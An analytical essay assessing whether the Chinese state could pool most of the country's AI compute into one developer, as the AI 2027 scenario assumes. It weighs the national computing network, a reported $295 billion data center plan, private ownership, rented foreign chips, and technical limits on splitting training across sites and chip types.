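If AI chips are distributed in proportion to data center capacity, ByteDance has about 20% of China's compute and roughly 2% of the world's. These are rough guesses, and ByteDance's clusters abroad could raise them. The 20% is close to the 17% that Dean's figures give for an average big Chinese technology company, so the earlier comparison for a race without pooling is still fairly accurate. To reach the "almost 50%" of the scenario's collective, ByteDance would have to combine with at least two companies of similar size.

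### The authors' own grading

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compares the scenario's first year with what happened. The group judged compute growth to be mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about compute. The grading doesn't cover the pooling of Chinese compute, which only starts in the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, and the group seems not to have graded that chapter since.

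Overall, the authors found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If the whole story ran at that pace from April 2025, the Chinese leadership would start pooling compute around March 2027. The absence of a CDZ in December 2026 would then be weak evidence about whether China will build one, provided that AI progress is what persuades the leadership, as in the story. On the same schedule, the CDZ would reach 2 million H100e around February 2028, when Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 141,000.

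## Could the Chinese state pool most of the country's AI compute?

The Chinese state could probably decide where most new AI chips go, but none of its known policies would give one developer most of the country's compute. Its main programme, the national computing network, links data centers so that many users can share them. To pool as much compute as AI 2027 assumes, the state would also have to take compute from private companies that use it for their own products, and there is little evidence that officials want to do this.

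### The national computing network

Under China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), officials are connecting data centers across the country and building platforms that route computing jobs among them. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short essays on the plan, that US export controls limit how many advanced chips China can get. The state therefore wants to get more work out of the chips it has by sending jobs to data centers with spare capacity. She thinks the state can do little more to speed up chip development but can directly improve how the country uses its chips.

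In April 2026, the leadership made the network one of six kinds of essential infrastructure, alongside water, power, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. In July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, officials and engineers presented the goal of making computing power a basic public utility, as easy to use as electric light. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports a three-stage roadmap that Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, outlined there:

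- **Pooling resources nationwide.** Gao considers this about 70% complete, meaning that roughly 70% of China's computing resources are in a single database that updates in real time.
- **Coordinating tasks among selected participants.** Over the next five years, this would happen within companies or between companies that cooperate.
- **Moving tasks freely among providers.** Users would not know where their work runs. Gao thinks this could take one or two decades.

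Gao's 70% measures how much of the country's computing is in a directory, while the scenario's 75% is the share of China's compute used for DeepCent in August 2027. Officials can use a directory to find chips, but it doesn't give them the right to assign work to those chips. The second stage is closer to the scenario, in which rival companies split tasks between their data centers by the end of 2026. Gao allows up to five years for a version of this, though a single project could probably move faster than a public utility because it needs only a few companies' engineers to agree on how to divide the work.

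By September, China had built more than 70 transmission corridors between computing hubs and other regions, and officials had approved 17 regional nodes for connecting data centers. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) also describes a national service platform that is gradually connecting platforms in 31 provincial-level regions. Its marketplace has over 10,000 business users and more than 200 service providers. An industry expert in China Daily's *Connecting nation's computing networks* (2026) expects the latest telecommunications plan to join this computing power with mobile, fiber and satellite networks in one industrial system. These projects make compute easier to share among many customers, which is nearly the opposite of reserving it for DeepCent.

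### The $295 billion plan

Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* first reported the plan on 9 June 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Agencies including the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on connected data centers. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them. Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. The government would raise most of the money through sovereign debt and state investment funds, and aims to connect the country's scattered facilities by 2028.

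In June the plan was still in early discussions, and Bloomberg's sources warned that details could change. Nine days later, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao told reporters that market forces would play a decisive role in the network, with the commission coordinating and giving guidance. China Daily covered that news conference in *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026) and published another article on the network in September. Neither article includes a budget, so the 2 trillion yuan is best treated as a draft figure.

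*China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) likens the plan to earlier campaigns that built national champions such as Huawei. The comparison fits the chipmakers, but the plan includes no national champion among AI developers. The carriers would run data centers for other organizations, and Bloomberg links the network to the spread of AI in healthcare, transport and city management.

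The budget is also smaller than private investment. It comes to about $59 billion a year, while Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu alone were investing at a rate of $80 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. Bloomberg's sources say the 2 trillion yuan excludes private companies' spending. If both continued at these rates, the state would account for at most 42% of the combined total, and less once ByteDance is included. Some of the state and private money pays for things other than AI chips, but the plan alone seems unlikely to account for 80% of new chips, the share that AI 2027 sends to the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ).

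The plan could still absorb much of China's domestic chip supply. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) warns that limited local production could make the 2028 target hard to meet. A rough calculation supports the warning. If half the money bought AI servers at $35,000 per H100e, the plan would buy about 840,000 H100e a year. That price is roughly Dean's estimate of what US companies paid in 2025, plus the 60% premium that the AI Futures Project attributes to export controls. If 80% of those H100e were Chinese, they would equal three quarters of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

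### Linking, steering and pooling

"Pooling" can mean three different policies. The state can link data centers so that many users share them, steer chips and money toward firms it favors, or give one developer most of the country's compute, as the AI 2027 scenario requires.

Subsidies are an example of steering. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management writes in DigiChina that energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centers with Chinese AI chips. The Ministry of Finance has also proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when government buyers compare bids.

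| Policy | Links data centers for many users | Steers chips or money to favored firms | Gives one developer most of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| National computing network | Yes | No | No |
| $295 billion draft plan | Yes | Yes, to Chinese chipmakers and state telecom carriers | No |
| Power subsidies and procurement preferences | No | Yes, to Chinese chipmakers and their customers | No |
| AI 2027's collective and CDZ | Only among members | Yes | Yes |

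Linking would make a later merger somewhat easier, because officials would know where the chips are and the cables would already exist. It would also create thousands of customers who would lose service if the state gave the chips to someone else.

### What the state can already control

The best argument that pooling is feasible is that the state only needs to control new chips. China's official figure for AI computing capacity rose 177% in the year to June 2026, so capacity added in that year made up 64% of the total. If the state had sent 80% of this new capacity to one project, the project would have had 51% of the country's capacity without taking any older chips. Capacity grew more slowly between March and June, by about 16%. At that pace, the same policy would give the project 36% of the country's capacity after a year.

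The state strongly influences where new capacity goes. According to Schaefer, the Five-Year Plan restores central authority over the location of data centers, after years of local governments building them with little regard for demand. Bloomberg's sources say the government also wants to integrate the power grid with the data center project, which could raise total investment to at least 5 trillion yuan. Cheap power also attracts private companies. By mid-2026, 20 of the country's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence in Inner Mongolia and had invested a total of more than 200 billion yuan there.

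The state also has strong influence through finance. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reports in the same forum that some major banks aim to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30%. State shareholding looks weaker. In March 2025, officials announced a venture fund for AI and other advanced technology that they expect to raise $138 billion over 20 years, according to Nover's *China announces a state backed AI fund*. That is about $7 billion a year, some of it from private firms, for many kinds of technology. A fund of that size can buy stakes in start-ups, but it would not give the state control of ByteDance or Alibaba.

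The evidence on chips is more mixed. In May 2026, a Chinese security agency cleared nine types of domestic AI chips, including chips from Huawei and Alibaba, which made wider use in sensitive sectors possible. The US had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to Chinese customers, but shipments had not begun by June. Bloomberg interprets the delay as a sign of Beijing's growing confidence in local chips. If officials can hold back imports that companies want, they could presumably also approve them only for a favored buyer. But the reporting shows the state influencing which chips companies buy, while the pooling in AI 2027 would require it to decide who gets them. Sun writes that the state doesn't direct firms to build specific models or adopt particular chips, but shapes incentives so that firms follow national priorities before they are required to.

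Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that China's hierarchical system can quickly align laws, approvals and local experiments once the leadership decides that a sector is strategic. She also says regulators tend to leave a new technology alone until a problem becomes obvious, then step in abruptly. Her examples are about regulation, so they are better evidence that the state could act as quickly as it does in the scenario in mid-2026 than that it could order competing companies to merge.

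### Private companies and their products

Most of the objections to pooling come from analysts writing about Chinese policy in general, not about AI 2027. Critics of the scenario's treatment of China mostly had other complaints. Many told the AI Futures Project that it underestimated China's ability to compete, and *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* criticizes the scenario for neglecting Chinese chip production. The AI Futures Project itself expresses some doubt about pooling when it calls fast, nearly complete centralization a conservative assumption.

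Ownership is the most serious obstacle. By Dean's figures for late 2024, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu owned two thirds of the compute that China used. Their true share may be lower, because Dean doesn't list the state telecom carriers separately. Even so, a project could reach 75% only by including these companies or by diverting new chips away from them for a long time. Bloomberg found it unclear how the planned state network would work alongside private data centers.

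The Five-Year Plan suggests that the state does not intend to take companies over. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes that it gives leading companies more autonomy on state-funded technology projects, including over technical approach, partners and spending. The state also wants organizations to move their computing to public clouds such as Alibaba's, because small private installations use chips inefficiently. Giving most of Alibaba's chips to DeepCent would undermine that policy. Several AI developers have also sold shares to the public, so a merger would now affect outside investors as well as founders.

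In AI 2027, the collective forms gradually while China's stock of chips grows quickly, so companies could keep their current services and give up only their growth. That would still be a large sacrifice for companies competing to sell AI, so they would have reason to resist or hide capacity. The state could probably force them to comply, but it's less clear that engineers from rival companies would then work well together within months.

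### Does Beijing want a single AGI project?

Chinese policy documents focus far more on spreading AI through the economy than on AGI. Johanna Costigan, one of the forum's editors, notes that the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention AGI. The Five-Year Plan only encourages exploring paths toward "general-purpose AI", which refers to AI's range of uses rather than to humanlike intelligence. Costigan concludes that officials consider AGI worth pursuing but don't want it to become the country's only approach. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says Chinese labs are usually seen as fast followers that focus on spreading open models.

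None of the forum's contributors describes a single national project to build AGI. Triolo highlights the closest match to the CDZ, a proposal by planners to explore building "ultra-large intelligent computing clusters". The same plan supports government purchases of computing services and cheaper compute for small companies, so even a very large cluster might serve many customers.

This is good evidence that pooling was not public policy in the first half of 2026, but weaker evidence about what the leadership would do if it became alarmed. In the scenario, the General Secretary changes his mind only in mid-2026, so policy documents from a few months earlier would look much like the real ones. A government could also keep an AGI project secret, although if it diverted most of the country's new chips, it would struggle to hide this from the companies that had ordered them.

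### Scattered centers and rented chips

Schaefer describes small, scattered data centers, which arose because local governments raced to meet targets and state bodies ran their own machines, all competing for the same limited supply of AI chips. This makes it harder to assemble a large cluster. But spare capacity is the easiest compute for the state to take, since nobody's business depends on it. How useful it is depends on the chips. Many small groups of older chips could run finished models or small experiments but would contribute almost nothing to a large training run. The move to public clouds may help the state more in the long run, because a national project would have fewer companies to bring in.

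Chips abroad would be harder to pool. Chinese companies can remotely use chips in a Malaysian data center, but the Chinese state can't seize those chips or move them to Tianwan. ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign compute makes up 37% of the total available to China. If the project couldn't use any of that compute, it could pool at most 63% of the total.

The US government has made remote use harder. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access" by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). A state AGI project would presumably be among the customers least likely to get approval.

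The limit affects AI 2027's figures unequally. The story counts only chips in China, so its 75% could still hold without rented compute. Dean's 90% for December 2027 includes compute abroad, which is half of the forecast's "rest of the world" category. That half is 2.5% of world compute, or about a fifth of China's 13%. Without it, the pooled share could not exceed roughly 80%, unless smugglers had already brought some of those chips into China.

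### What can run at separate sites

Distance matters most for pretraining, the first phase of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of text. Thousands of chips work on the same model and must combine their results after every small step. If the connections are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. Dean estimates that OpenAI used an average of 250,000 H100s in 2024 but could train on only about 100,000 together, partly because the links between its data centers were too weak.

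Most other work is easy to split across sites. Each site can run its own copy of a finished model to serve customers or write training data, and separate experiments need to exchange little data. Post-training, which improves a model through practice and feedback, can be partly split. Distant sites can generate the practice attempts, while a tightly connected cluster updates the model. OpenBrain works this way in the scenario's March 2027 chapter, with three data centers producing training data and two updating the weights.

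Dean's forecast of how a leading AI company divides its compute suggests how much this matters. The last column is an assessment based on how often the chips must exchange data.

| Work | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 | Can distant sites share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 16% | 3% | 1% | With difficulty |
| Post-training | 24% | 27% | 19% | Partly |
| Producing training data | 20% | 27% | 22% | Yes |
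| Research experiments | 6% | 14% | 35% | Yes, if each experiment fits at one site |
| AIs doing research work | 4% | 6% | 6% | Yes |
| Serving customers | 28% | 20% | 13% | Yes |
| Monitoring | 2% | 3% | 4% | Yes |

Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess, and a Chinese project might divide its work differently. But if the figures are roughly right, scattered data centers are only a modest obstacle to pooling compute, because DeepCent would need one large cluster for pretraining and could do most of its other work elsewhere. Huawei's Horinger campus, at about 81,000 H100e, is already close to the size of the cluster Dean describes for OpenAI in 2024, though far too small for the training runs in the scenario.

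AI 2027 leaves a security problem unresolved. By February 2027, DeepCent has closed the CDZ's external connections to protect it from cyberattacks, which makes it hard for the 1.5 million or so H100e outside to exchange models and data with the site. The AI Futures Project recognizes this drawback for OpenBrain, which keeps fast links between its data centers because cutting them would slow training too much. Chips outside a closed CDZ would have to do more independent work, which fits the "lower-stakes" role that AI 2027 gives them in August. They would still count toward the pooled share but add less to the main research effort.

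### Combining Nvidia and Huawei chips

Mixing Nvidia and Huawei chips in one training run is difficult because they differ in speed, memory, networking and software. If the work is divided equally, the faster chips sit idle until the slower ones finish. Engineers must also make the two sets of software produce compatible results.

AI 2027 accepts this objection but argues in footnote 45 that overcoming the difficulty mostly takes effort and testing, which the stolen Agent-2 largely finishes within about a month. That answer depends on the theft succeeding in February 2027, so Agent-2 could not help the collective in 2026, when its members first try to combine their data centers.

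A simpler solution is for DeepCent to avoid mixing chips within a single run, by pretraining on one make of chip at one site and giving other work to sites with different hardware. Developers are already adapting to Chinese chips. Sun reports that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) optimized its GLM models for Huawei and Cambricon chips before the government had finished the Five-Year Plan. Sorting work by chip would reduce the software problem but limit the largest run to the biggest group of matching chips. Any remaining inefficiency would make pooling less useful. If DeepCent's chips did two thirds as much useful work per H100e as OpenBrain's, the 10% of world compute that DeepCent has in the August 2027 chapter would be equivalent to about 6.7%.
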